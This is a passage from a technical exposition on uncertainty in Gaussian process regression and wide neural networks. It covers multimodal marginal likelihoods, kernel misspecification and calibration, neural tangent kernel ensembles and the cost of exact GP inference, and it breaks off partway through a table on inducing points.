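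But this function of $\theta$ can have several peaks, as Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, points out. The standard illustration is in the 2006 textbook by Rasmussen and Williams. It has seven observations, which fit either a quickly varying function measured with little noise or a slowly varying one measured with a lot. A dataset of this kind has measurements at $x = -5, -3, 0, 0.1, 1, 4.9, 5$ with values $0, -0.5, 1, 0.7, 0, 1, 0.7$. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1, the terms are:

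| Length scale | Noise (standard deviation) | Fit term | Complexity term | Total, with the constant −6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −2.1 | +2.8 | −5.7 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −2.8 | +1.7 | −7.5 |
| 10 | 0.47 | −3.1 | +2.8 | −6.7 |

The top and bottom rows lie close to separate local maxima. At a length scale of 3, no noise level gives a total much above −7.5, so an optimiser that starts at a long length scale and only moves uphill will usually stay there. The two solutions differ most in the gaps in the data. At $x=3$, the short length scale gives a prediction of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.97, and the long one gives 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The data are only about 2.6 times as likely under the short length scale as under the long one.

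The ambiguity in the sine example from the start of the argument returns if the GP's kernel has a tunable frequency. Suppose the kernel is $k(x,x') = \cos\big(\omega(x-x')\big)$ and the data are measurements of $\sin(x)$ at the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The differences $x-x'$ between measurement points are all whole numbers, so $\omega = 1$ and $\omega = 1+2\pi$ give exactly the same matrix $K$ and the same marginal likelihood. At $x = 0.5$, the GP predicts about 0.48 with the first frequency and −0.48 with the second, each with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel avoided this ambiguity only because the choice of kernel had already resolved it.

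### How often does the fit go wrong?

Engineers have often assumed that GPs are very robust to overfitting. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 3,170 simulations covering regression, classification and the search for optimal designs. The regression problems had between 4 and 80 inputs, with 5 or 20 training points per input and two noise levels. The study ran each setting ten times and measured errors at 5,000 test points.

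They fitted GPs with GPyTorch, a widely used library, and with GP+, their own package, which includes their remedies. They used the default settings of both. The table shows the median error at the lower noise level with 20 points per input. Predicting the average output everywhere would give an error of 1.

| Problem | Inputs | GPyTorch | GP+, squared-exponential kernel | GP+, power-exponential kernel |
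|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 20 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Ackley | 40 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| Dixon-Price | 40 | 1.000 | 0.382 | 0.106 |
| Rosenbrock | 80 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.189 |

On the three larger problems, GPyTorch's defaults learned only the average, even with 800 or 1,600 training points. A simple calculation suggests that the starting length scales were probably too short. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between two points is $D/6$, where $D$ is the number of inputs. If every length scale starts at 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of 0.26 with 4 inputs, but about 0.000002 with 40. The observations are then almost uncorrelated under the GP, and small changes to the length scales barely alter the likelihood, so the optimiser has almost no gradient to follow. The two packages may also differ in other defaults, so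 the table does not isolate the optimiser's contribution.

Johnson and colleagues give three reasons why maximum likelihood can fail. Its theoretical guarantees need large datasets, which become rare as the number of inputs grows. The surface has poor local optima and flat regions, which particularly affect the noise estimate. And the method finds the best settings for a given kernel without indicating whether the kernel suits the problem. Their remedies address the search:

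- Optimise the logarithms of the hyperparameters, which gives the surface larger gradients.
- Keep each hyperparameter within bounds, using a smooth limit so that the optimiser does not oscillate at the edge.
- Start from 16 well-spread settings and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

These steps help a lot but do not always succeed. On the Rosenbrock problem in the table, the power-exponential kernel's error had a standard deviation of 0.64 across the ten runs, more than three times the median error. More starts would reduce this variation but take much more computation.

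A Gaussian process can also predict well but give poor error bars. On a structural buckling problem with 20 training points, GP+ was about as accurate as TabPFN 2.5, a network pre-trained on synthetic datasets (median errors of 0.34 and 0.39). Their 95% intervals were compared using a score that penalises both wide intervals and true values that fall outside them, so lower is better. GP+ scored 6.9 and TabPFN 2.5 scored 1.4. With 80 points, GP+ had the better score, 0.20 against 0.35.

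*Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) also notes that maximum likelihood usually gives a satisfactory mean but seldom a well-calibrated distribution. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* shows the same mismatch between accuracy and calibration for a standard test function with two inputs and 150 noise-free observations. It also finds that no hyperparameter setting within the chosen kernel family can reach certain combinations of accuracy and calibration, so a better optimiser cannot reach them either.

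### A surprise that does not widen the error bar

With fixed hyperparameters, the error bar does not widen when an observation is surprising. In the two-point example, the standard deviation at $x=0.5$ would still be 0.19 if the second observation were 10 instead of 1, even though a jump that large is extremely improbable under a kernel with variance 1.

Refitting the kernel's variance $v$ repairs part of this. If the length scale stays at 1 and the noise variance at 1% of $v$, the likelihood is highest at

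$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\,y^\top R^{-1}y, \qquad R = \frac{K+\sigma^2 I}{v}.$$

This gives $\hat v = 0.77$ when the second observation is 1 and $\hat v = 77$ when it is 10, so the standard deviation at $x=0.5$ rises from 0.17 to 1.7. If one keeps $v$ at 1, $\hat v$ can still be used as a warning. Candido and colleagues check their fits with a version of it and expect a value near 1.

But refitting the single variance $v$ scales every error bar by the same factor. If a reactor's temperature responds smoothly over most of the design space but changes abruptly in one corner, the refitted $v$ makes the error bars too wide in the smooth part and may still leave them too narrow in the corner. Here the GP needs a kernel whose length scale or variance can change with the input.

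### When the kernel is wrong

Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, writes that the kernel determines almost all of a GP's generalisation properties, which is why two software packages that he recommends deliberately provide no default. To see what a wrong choice does to coverage, keep the two-point design and predict at $x=0.5$ with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1. The stated standard deviation is 0.19, and the 90% interval extends 0.31 either side. Now draw the true function from various other GPs, all with variance 1:

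| True function drawn from | Actual error (standard deviation) | Truth inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed kernel | 0.19 | 90% |
| Same kernel, length scale 2 | 0.11 | nearly 100% |
| Same kernel, length scale 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Exponential kernel $e^{-\lvert x-x'\rvert}$, which gives rough functions | 0.70 | 34% |

Estimating the length scale from plenty of data could correct the middle two rows. No length scale is right for the last row, because every draw from a squared-exponential GP is infinitely smooth.

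*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* reviews what theorists have proved about such errors. Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under suitable conditions, overconfidence grows slowly at most when maximum likelihood fits only the overall variance. With $n$ noise-free observations, the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$. Hadji and Szabó found a more serious failure in 2021 for squared-exponential kernels whose length scale comes from maximum likelihood. For a large class of true functions, the coverage of regions meant to contain the whole function falls to zero as the data grow. Widening the regions restores coverage only under extra assumptions about the function's regularity.

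A kernel can also be far more restrictive than it looks. Cahuana Medrano and colleagues built one for parton distributions by adding up infinitely many functions with random coefficients, which sounds very flexible. But they had correlated the coefficients so strongly that the sum collapsed to

$$k(x,x') = g(x)\,g(x')$$

for a single fixed function $g$. Every draw from this GP is a multiple of $g$. After one noise-free measurement at any point $x_1$ where $g$ is not zero, the posterior variance is

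$$g(x)^2 - \frac{g(x)^2\,g(x_1)^2}{g(x_1)^2} = 0$$

at every input, however little the true function resembles $g$. In their tests this kernel disagreed with the data. A version with independent coefficients did better but still understated the error at small $x$, where there was little information.

Candido and colleagues warn that the kernel almost completely determines how a GP extrapolates, and that the data cannot correct a mistaken assumption about extrapolation. They call the squared-exponential kernel the textbook example of a bad kernel because it is a strong prior chosen for its simplicity, and they expect similar problems from the variant in their own study. They also show that when measurements are perfectly precise, a GP reproduces the measured data exactly whatever its hyperparameters, but the function can still be wrong away from those data. A perfect fit to the training data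 therefore doesn't show that the kernel is right.

### Averaging instead of choosing

The Bayesian reply is to put a prior on the hyperparameters too and average over all plausible values. If $m_\theta(x)$ and $s_\theta^2(x)$ are the GP's mean and variance for given $\theta$, and $\bar m(x)$ is the average of the means, the full variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid y\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y}\big[s_\theta^2(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y}\Big[\big(m_\theta(x)-\bar m(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

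Picking a single best value sets the right-hand term to zero. In the seven-point example, weighting the two peaks by their heights gives an average prediction of 0.31 at $x=3$, with a standard deviation of 0.86. The resulting error bar is four times as wide as the one from the long length scale alone, but slightly narrower than the one from the short length scale, so averaging does not always add uncertainty.

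The posterior for $\theta$ has no closed form, so *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (Lalchand and Rasmussen, 2019) approximates it with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or a fitted Gaussian, both also used for network weights. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (Lalchand, Burt and colleagues, 2022) extends sampling to the approximate GPs used for larger datasets, and reports that optimised hyperparameters can be severely biased and lead to understated uncertainty. Averaging predictions over $\theta$ gives a mixture of Gaussians, with reportedly wider bounds than a single setting gives (*Adaptive Gaussian process surrogates for Bayesian inference*, 2018). *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2013) found that averaging quantified uncertainty better than a single setting did in classification. The benefit is likely to be largest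 with few data or many inputs, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026).

When fitting a parton distribution, Candido and colleagues sampled their kernel's three hyperparameters instead of optimising them, because fixing each at a single best value can greatly change the posterior variance. With 248 simulated measurements, the posterior for the length-scale parameter peaked near 1.7 and stayed fairly flat towards larger values. Optimisation would have fixed the parameter at 1.7, even though larger values were not much less plausible. The result averaged over the samples recovered the known input function within its stated error.

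Sampling can fail too, as Cahuana Medrano and colleagues found in 2025 with lattice calculations, which simulate the forces between quarks on a grid. Their data constrain a parton distribution $q(x)$ through integrals such as

$$M(\nu) = \int_0^1 \cos(\nu x)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

and are available only up to some maximum $\nu$. Behaviour at small $x$ depends mostly on the missing large values of $\nu$. They ran closure tests, in which one generates data from a known function and checks whether the method recovers it. When they let the kernel's overall variance vary along with the other hyperparameters, most of the reconstructions understated the uncertainty.

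A likely reason is that the same variance describes how far the function departs from the prior mean where there are data and sets the size of the error bar where there are none. If the prior mean already describes the data well, the likelihood is higher for a small variance, which also shrinks the error bar in the region without data. They therefore fixed the variance by a rule and sampled only the remaining hyperparameters. The rule required the uncertainty beyond the last data point to reach at least 1.3 times that point's error bar or 30% of its value, whichever was larger. It worked in their tests, but it is a judgement about how wide an extrapolation should be and was not learned from the data.

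### Averaging over kernels

The same formula for the variance covers a list of different kernels, with a sum in place of the integral. Cahuana Medrano and colleagues weight kernel $i$ by

$$w_i \propto e^{-\mathrm{IC}_i/2},$$

where the information criterion $\mathrm{IC}_i$ is lower for kernels that explain the data well without too much flexibility. Suppose two kernels predict 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their criteria are equal, the average is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.8, because the disagreement counts as uncertainty. If the criteria differ by 10, the weaker kernel gets a weight of 0.7%, and the standard deviation is only 1.03.

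In the lattice study, most of the weight usually fell on a few models, and sometimes on only one. The team tried three criteria and a plain average, and all four gave similar results for most of the synthetic datasets. They differed most for the dataset with the shortest range of $\nu$, where the data were weakest and an error bar matters most. There, two criteria concentrated the weight on one model and gave a different error bar from the other two averages. On real lattice data, the central values again agreed, but the error bars depended on the criterion more often.

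Averaging over kernels can't account for a kernel that nobody thought to include. Closure tests, which exposed the faulty kernels above, offer some protection, but only if the known function in the test resembles the unknown one. The lattice team took its known function from NNPDF4.0, an existing fit to experimental data, so a method that passed the test could still fail on a real distribution with a feature that the fit lacks.

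### Is this the network's problem again?

Fitting a Gaussian process's hyperparameters is the same kind of problem as training a network, but much smaller if the kernel is simple. With three hyperparameters, a grid of 30 values each needs 27,000 evaluations of the marginal likelihood. This is feasible for a few hundred observations and will find every peak that isn't too narrow for the grid spacing. For each hyperparameter setting, the prediction and its variance are exact. Sampling three hyperparameters is also routine, whereas even the latest samplers for networks have no guarantee of convergence. Johnson and colleagues add that studies of squared-exponential kernels have found that the marginal likelihood surface becomes more convex as the dataset grows.

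That advantage shrinks as the kernel gains hyperparameters. With one length scale per input, an 80-input problem has more than 80 hyperparameters, far too many for a grid search, and the result can depend on where the search starts. This reintroduces procedural uncertainty, which is zero for a fixed kernel. A deep kernel, which passes the inputs through a neural network before comparing them, brings it back in full because all the network's weights become hyperparameters. The finding about growing convexity does not readily carry over to such kernels.

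The choice of kernel is the more serious omission, because even a perfect search for the optimum would not correct a poor kernel. Running the search from sixteen starting points can expose a poor local optimum. Testing the GP against new simulations can expose a poor kernel, but only within the range they cover. Beyond that range, the GP's error bar follows from the modeller's assumption about how the function behaves.

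## Does a very wide network become a Gaussian process?

A modeller can derive a kernel from a neural network instead of picking one from a short list. Two results connect very wide networks to Gaussian processes. One concerns untrained networks with random weights, and the other concerns how gradient descent changes them. The two results lead to different kernels, so the Gaussian error bars from a deep ensemble of very wide networks usually don't match any Bayesian posterior.

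### Untrained networks

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of $H$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi(w_j x + a_j),$$

and draw every $v_j$, $w_j$ and $a_j$ independently from a standard Gaussian. Now fix any finite set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Each neuron contributes a random list of $k$ numbers, $v_j\phi(w_jx_1+a_j), \dots, v_j\phi(w_jx_k+a_j)$. The lists are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their sum divided by $\sqrt H$ approaches a joint Gaussian as $H$ grows, so the function approaches a GP. Its kernel is

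$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(wx+a)\,\phi(wx'+a)\big].$$

Neal's original argument assumed a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026) prove the result under weaker conditions in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*. The weights must be independent with mean zero and finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian, and the neurons' outputs need only a finite mean square.

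For ReLU the kernel has a closed form. If the inputs to a neuron at $x$ and $x'$ have standard deviations $s$ and $s'$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$K(x,x') = \frac{s s'}{2\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big].$$

In this network $s^2 = 1 + x^2$, so the prior standard deviation of $f$ is 0.7 at $x=0$ and 7.1 at $x=10$. The network's error bar keeps growing far from the data, whereas a squared-exponential kernel's error bar levels off.

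The limit describes this network's output well at modest widths. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a Gaussian. For this network it equals $15/H$ at every input, which is 1.5 for ten neurons and 0.015 for a thousand.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extend the argument to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. With $d$ inputs, weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ (before dividing by the width) and offset variance $\sigma_b^2$, the kernel follows layer by layer:

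$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad K^{\ell}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\phi(z')\big].$$

The pair $(z,z')$ is Gaussian, with covariances given by $K^{\ell-1}$ at $x$ and $x'$. Conditioning the resulting GP on data is exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network, so the integral has a formula in this case, unlike for a finite network.

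Approximate inference can still fail in this limit. Coker and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for one type of activation function, the average prediction of mean-field variational inference goes to zero as the network widens, whatever the data. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022) describe this result in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*.

### Training becomes linear regression

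The second result uses the same linear expansion as the Laplace approximation, but around the random starting weights $\theta_0$ instead of the trained ones:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + J_0(x)(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network and $J_0(x)$ holds its derivatives. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

$$\Theta(x,x') = J_0(x)\,J_0(x')^\top.$$

The neural tangent kernel determines how much a training step on the error at $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 and showed that in the infinite-width limit it is the same for every random seed and stays constant during training.

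A wide version of the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$ shows why. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_jb_j\,x, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (a_j^2+b_j^2)\,xx',$$

with standard Gaussian starting weights, so that $\Theta$ is close to $2xx'$ when $m$ is large. Suppose the slope starts near zero and training has to raise it to 4. The pairs share the work, and each weight moves by only about $2/\sqrt m$. The kernel grows by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{1 + 16/m}$, an increase of 61% with 10 pairs, 8% with 100, and 0.08% with 10,000.

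Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that if the training steps are small enough, the gap between a network of width $n$ and its linearised version shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits. The kernel's change during training fell roughly as $1/n$, as in the two-weight example.

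With $J_0$ fixed, the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, so training is linear regression on the features $J_0(x)$. Let $X$ hold the training inputs, $y$ the outputs and $\eta$ the step size. After training time $t$, the predictions on the training data are

$$f_t(X) = y + e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\,\big(f_0(X) - y\big),$$

and at the end of training the prediction at any input is

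$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

If $\Theta(X,X)$ is invertible, the training error provably goes to zero, and the formula gives the function that training reaches from each starting point. Because $f_0$ is Gaussian over random seeds, $f_\infty$ is Gaussian too.

The full loss surface of a very wide network is still non-convex, but almost every starting point has a good minimum nearby, and the surface between the two is nearly bowl-shaped. Training from different seeds still leads to different minima and different functions. The result is consistent with Do and colleagues' proof that training can miss the lowest error, because the inactive layers in that proof become vanishingly rare as the width grows.

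### Why an ordinary ensemble is not a posterior

Let $r = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ be the row of weights that a trained network gives to the observations. Since $f_0$ is a draw from a GP with kernel $K$, the variance over seeds is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\infty(x)\big) = K(x,x) - 2\,r\,K(X,x) + r\,K(X,X)\,r^\top.$$

In a GP posterior, a single kernel determines both the weights on the data and the variance. Here those weights come from $\Theta$ and the randomness comes from $K$. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on the whole network does not sample the posterior of any probabilistic model, unless the two kernels are proportional. They are proportional in the two-weight example, where $K = xx'$ and $\Theta$ approaches $2xx'$.

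In general, the last layer's weights contribute exactly $K$ to the NTK, and the earlier layers add more. Training adjusts every layer, but the variance of the starting function includes only the last layer's contribution.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, supply the missing variance. For each ensemble member, they:

1. Draw the starting weights $\theta_0$ as usual, then draw a second, independent set and replace its last layer with zeros. Call this second set $\theta^*$.
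2. Add the function $\delta(x) = J_0(x)\,\theta^*$ to the network's output, and never train it.
3. Train the network so that the sum fits the data.

Before training, the sum has covariance $\Theta$ in the infinite-width limit, so each trained member is a draw from the GP posterior with kernel $\Theta$. This version assumes noise-free data. For noisy data, each member also needs its own noisy copy of the outputs and a penalty on its weights. The extra function adds almost no computation to an ordinary ensemble.

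One can also train only the last layer. Then $K$ determines both the weights on the data and the variance, and each network is a draw from the posterior of an infinitely wide Bayesian network. The drawback is that the hidden layers stay random, as in the random-feature models described earlier.

The differences are easy to calculate for the ReLU network above at infinite width, given one noise-free observation, $y=1$ at $x=0$:

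| Method | Prediction at $x=1$ | Standard deviation at $x=1$ | Standard deviation at $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the last layer only (posterior with kernel $K$) | 1.07 | 0.655 | 6.60 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.91 | 0.665 | 6.70 |
| Ensemble with the added function (posterior with kernel $\Theta$) | 0.91 | 1.083 | 9.82 |

With noise-free data, the ordinary ensemble's variance is at least that of the posterior with kernel $K$ and at most that of the posterior with kernel $\Theta$. The lower limit holds because the $K$ posterior's weights on the data minimize the variance expression, and the upper limit holds because replacing $K$ with $\Theta$ in that expression only adds variance. He and colleagues prove the upper limit and report that, with finite networks, their ensembles can outperform ordinary ones on unfamiliar inputs. Which error bar is the right size still depends on the prior,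 and the single observation in the table is not enough to determine it.

### Removing the seed with one extra network

If the aim is to remove procedural uncertainty, the formula for the trained network suggests a shortcut. Huang, Lam and Zhang proposed it in 2023 in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. They penalise weights for moving away from their starting values, so a very wide network trained on $n$ observations gives

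$$\hat f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\big(\Theta(X,X)+\lambda n I\big)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The seed enters only through $f_0$. Their procedural-noise-correcting predictor therefore trains a second network from the same starting weights and on the same inputs, but with every output replaced by the average output of an untrained network. For standard random weights this average is zero. The second network then reproduces the formula with $y=0$, which is exactly the seed's contribution, and subtracting it leaves

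$$\Theta(x,X)\,\big(\Theta(X,X)+\lambda n I\big)^{-1}y.$$

For example, if two seeds give 4.2 and 3.6 at the same input, the extra networks might give 0.3 and −0.3, and both corrected predictions would be 3.9. An extra network trained on zeros does not output zero everywhere, because gradient descent stops at a nearby minimum that roughly fits the zeros at the training inputs but keeps some of the starting function elsewhere.

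Once the seed's effect is gone, the remaining variation comes from the data, and there are two ways to turn it into a confidence interval:

- **Batching** splits the data into $m \ge 2$ batches and computes a corrected prediction from each. The interval is their mean plus or minus $t\,S/\sqrt m$, where $S$ is their standard deviation and $t$ comes from a $t$ distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.
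- **The cheap bootstrap** computes a corrected prediction from the full dataset and from each of $R \ge 1$ resampled datasets. The interval is the full-data prediction plus or minus $t\,S$, where $S$ is the root-mean-square difference between the resampled predictions and the full-data one, and $t$ has $R$ degrees of freedom.

Both methods need as few as four trained networks, and their coverage approaches the stated level as the data grow. But using only four can make the intervals very wide. With two batches, or four networks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, and the interval is on average about five times as wide as it would be if the variance were known. With four batches, or eight networks, it is 1.5 times as wide. The interval widths in the paper's experiments imply that the batching tests used four batches.

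In those experiments, 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of repetitions with batching, 97% to 100% with the cheap bootstrap, and 86% to 99% with Monte Carlo dropout. The corrected predictor was also more accurate. With 8 inputs and 1,024 training points, its mean squared error was 0.00020, compared with 0.00085 for a single network and 0.00038 for an ensemble of five.

However, the test conditions were favourable. The true function was a sum of sines with every input between 0 and 0.2, where a sine is almost a straight line. The noise was tiny, and the coverage test used a single input at the centre of the range. The hidden layers had 32 neurons per training point, or 32,768 for the largest dataset. The theory assumes full-batch training to convergence, so the correction does not cover randomness from the order of the data.

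### Linearising after training

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, avoid the need for extreme width. They train an ordinary network to weights $\hat\theta$ and replace it with its linear expansion there, as in the Laplace approximation. They then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to $\hat\theta$, train the linear model on the original data from that point, and repeat to build an ensemble. Each of these training problems is convex because the model really is linear in $\theta$. With squared error and enough weights to fit any set of outputs at the training inputs, the members are draws from a Gaussian with variance

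$$\gamma^2\Big(\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ is now the empirical NTK, calculated from the derivatives at $\hat\theta$. This is a noise-free GP posterior. Since $\gamma$ only scales the spread, one can choose it afterwards without retraining.

On three standard regression datasets, the results were:

| Dataset | Method | Error (RMSE) | NLL, lower is better | Time (seconds) |
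|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Linearised ensemble | 0.047 | −2.40 | 0.15 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.218 | −1.65 | 102 |
| | Linearised Laplace | 0.048 | −2.48 | 0.27 |
| Kin8nm | Linearised ensemble | 0.252 | −0.80 | 0.26 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.252 | −0.91 | 74 |
| | Linearised Laplace | 0.260 | −0.78 | 12 |
| Protein | Linearised ensemble | 0.623 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.741 | 0.20 | 1,015 |
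| | Linearised Laplace | 0.640 | 0.46 | 9.5 |

The times probably exclude training the original network, because on images of handwritten digits Wilson and colleagues list 257 seconds for the single network but only 106 for their method, which needs a trained network to run. Even the total of 363 seconds is far below the 2,845 seconds for the deep ensemble. On images of clothing, their method detected unfamiliar images better than the deep ensemble (0.90 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect), but its accuracy was slightly lower (89.1% against 89.6%).

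The method is fast because it stays near one solution, so it misses other minima, as the Laplace approximation does. Its variance formula also gives zero at every training input, however noisy the measurement there. The kernel determines where the error bar is wide, but the overall width depends on $\gamma$, which the user chooses.

### What changes when the kernel moves

In the infinite-width limit, the architecture determines the NTK independently of the data, so the network cannot learn features suited to the task. Finite networks can learn such features, and Wilson and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which the NTK of finite networks came to depend on the data during training. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves add that neurons in a finite network remain partly dependent on one another, which can affect the effective kernel and the calibration. They make the fixed kernel more flexible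 by mixing the kernels of four activation functions, but find that for some sets of inputs, different mixtures are hard to tell apart with limited data.

Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, examine how much the kernel moves in practice in a realistic fit of parton distributions. Their network is far from infinitely wide, with hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons. It has 763 weights and offsets and eight outputs, one for each combination of parton distributions. They generated synthetic values for 2,968 measurements from a known set of distributions and trained 120 networks, each with its own starting weights and noise.

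The kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then stayed nearly constant. Once it is constant, the trained function has an explicit form,

$$f_t = U(t)\,f_0 + V(t)\,Y,$$

where $Y$ holds the data, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ depend on the frozen kernel, the measurement precision and the training time. Training adds one pattern, or mode, after another. By time $t$, a mode with rate $h$ has covered a fraction $1-e^{-ht}$ of its final contribution. With the kernel frozen at epoch 15,000, about 106 modes were available, but the fit had learned only 8 of them by epoch 50, 17 by epoch 700 and 30 by epoch 20,000. Those 30 were enough to recover the known distributions within their errors. Extending the formula to the equivalent of 10 million epochs made all eight distributions much worse, because the data barely constrain the late modes, which mostly add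 noise. Stopping early therefore acts as regularisation, and the choice of stopping time affects the error bar.

The explicit form also separates the variance due to the starting weights from the variance due to the data. The data determined nearly all of the central prediction. By epoch 20,000, the starting weights accounted for about 10% of the variance for most of the distributions around $x = 0.1$, where there are plenty of data. In the extrapolation regions, the starting weights and the data contributed roughly equally, and for one distribution at small $x$ the starting weights' share reached 80%. For that distribution, the formula failed to reproduce the trained networks' error bars at small $x$, and Chiefa and colleagues cannot yet explain why.

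With the usual starting weights, even the kernel frozen before training predicted the fit fairly well. When they reduced the typical size of the starting weights from 0.2–0.3 to 0.01–0.02, the loss stalled for about 2,500 epochs before dropping suddenly. During the stall, the network was close to a linear function of its two inputs, $x$ and $\log x$, and the initial kernel described its training accurately, but only until the drop. When they applied the formula from the start with the kernel frozen at the end of training, it reached the known distributions within 500 epochs. Most of the training time had gone into finding a suitable kernel rather than fitting the data.

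These fits used plain gradient descent and left out the physical constraints that a full analysis imposes. It is unclear whether the results carry over to optimisers such as Adam. When the kernel changes during training, the convex description covers only the later part of training and uses a kernel produced by the earlier, non-convex part. Like a GP with a deep kernel, a GP posterior built on that kernel treats it as known, although another seed or dataset would have given a different one.

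## What does a Gaussian process cost, and how far can it be scaled?

Exact GP inference requires solving a linear system with one equation per observation, whether the kernel is a standard one or derived from a wide neural network. The computation is negligible for a few hundred simulation runs and prohibitive for a few million measurements.

### The cost of exact regression

The matrix of the system is $A = K + \sigma^2 I$. With $n$ observations it has $n^2$ entries, which take up $8n^2$ bytes in double precision. Software usually solves the system by Cholesky factorisation, which writes $A = LL^\top$ with $L$ zero above the diagonal. The algorithm works through the columns in turn. After column $j$ it updates the lower half of the remaining block, about $(n-j)^2/2$ entries, with a multiplication and a subtraction each. The total is

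$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(n-j)^2 \approx \frac{n^3}{3}.$$

Once $L$ is known, each new prediction takes about $2n$ operations for the mean and $n^2$ for the error bar.

Storing the covariance matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes for ten thousand observations and 8 terabytes for a million, and factorising it takes $3.3\times10^{11}$ and $3.3\times10^{17}$ operations respectively. A GPU that performs $10^{13}$ operations a second would factorise the smaller matrix in 0.03 seconds and the larger in nine hours, if the larger one fitted in its memory. Fitting the hyperparameters repeats the factorisation for every setting the optimiser tries.

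The cost of training a network grows only in proportion to $n$. A fully connected network with $P$ weights takes roughly $6P$ operations per example in each pass through the data. The table assumes 100,000 weights, 1,000 passes, and 100 factorisations to fit the GP:

| Observations | Exact GP | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3\times10^{10}$ | $6\times10^{11}$ | $3\times10^{12}$ |
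| 10,000 | $3\times10^{13}$ | $6\times10^{12}$ | $3\times10^{13}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $3\times10^{19}$ | $6\times10^{14}$ | $3\times10^{15}$ |

Under these assumptions, the GP needs less computation than one network up to about 4,000 observations, and less than the ensemble up to about 9,500. A larger network would raise both thresholds.

Memory is often a tighter limit than computing time. In *Applying Machine Learning Methods to Laser Acceleration of Protons* (2025), the GPU ran out of memory at about 40,000 observations. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues put the practical limit of direct methods near 10,000 observations in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (2025).

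### Inducing points

One way round the large matrix is to summarise the function by its values $u$ at $m$ chosen inputs $Z$, called inducing points, and to reconstruct it elsewhere as

$$f(x) \approx k(x,Z)\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,u.$$

With $m$ inducing points and $n$ observations, the number of operations falls to about $nm^2$, or $10^{12}$ for a million observations and 1,000 inducing points. A stochastic version trains on small batches, so the computation per step does not depend on $n$. In the laser study, 2,000 inducing points was a practical limit because training slowed markedly beyond that. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves use a related low-rank method, the Nyström approximation, for their network-derived kernels, and must also choose how many points to use and where to put them.

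The error bar can go wrong in both directions. Suppose we take 100 measurements at $x=0$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1, use a squared-exponential kernel with variance and length scale 1, and place a single inducing point at $x=1$. The standard deviations are:

| Input | Exact GP | One inducing point at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, where the data are | 0.01 | 0.80 |
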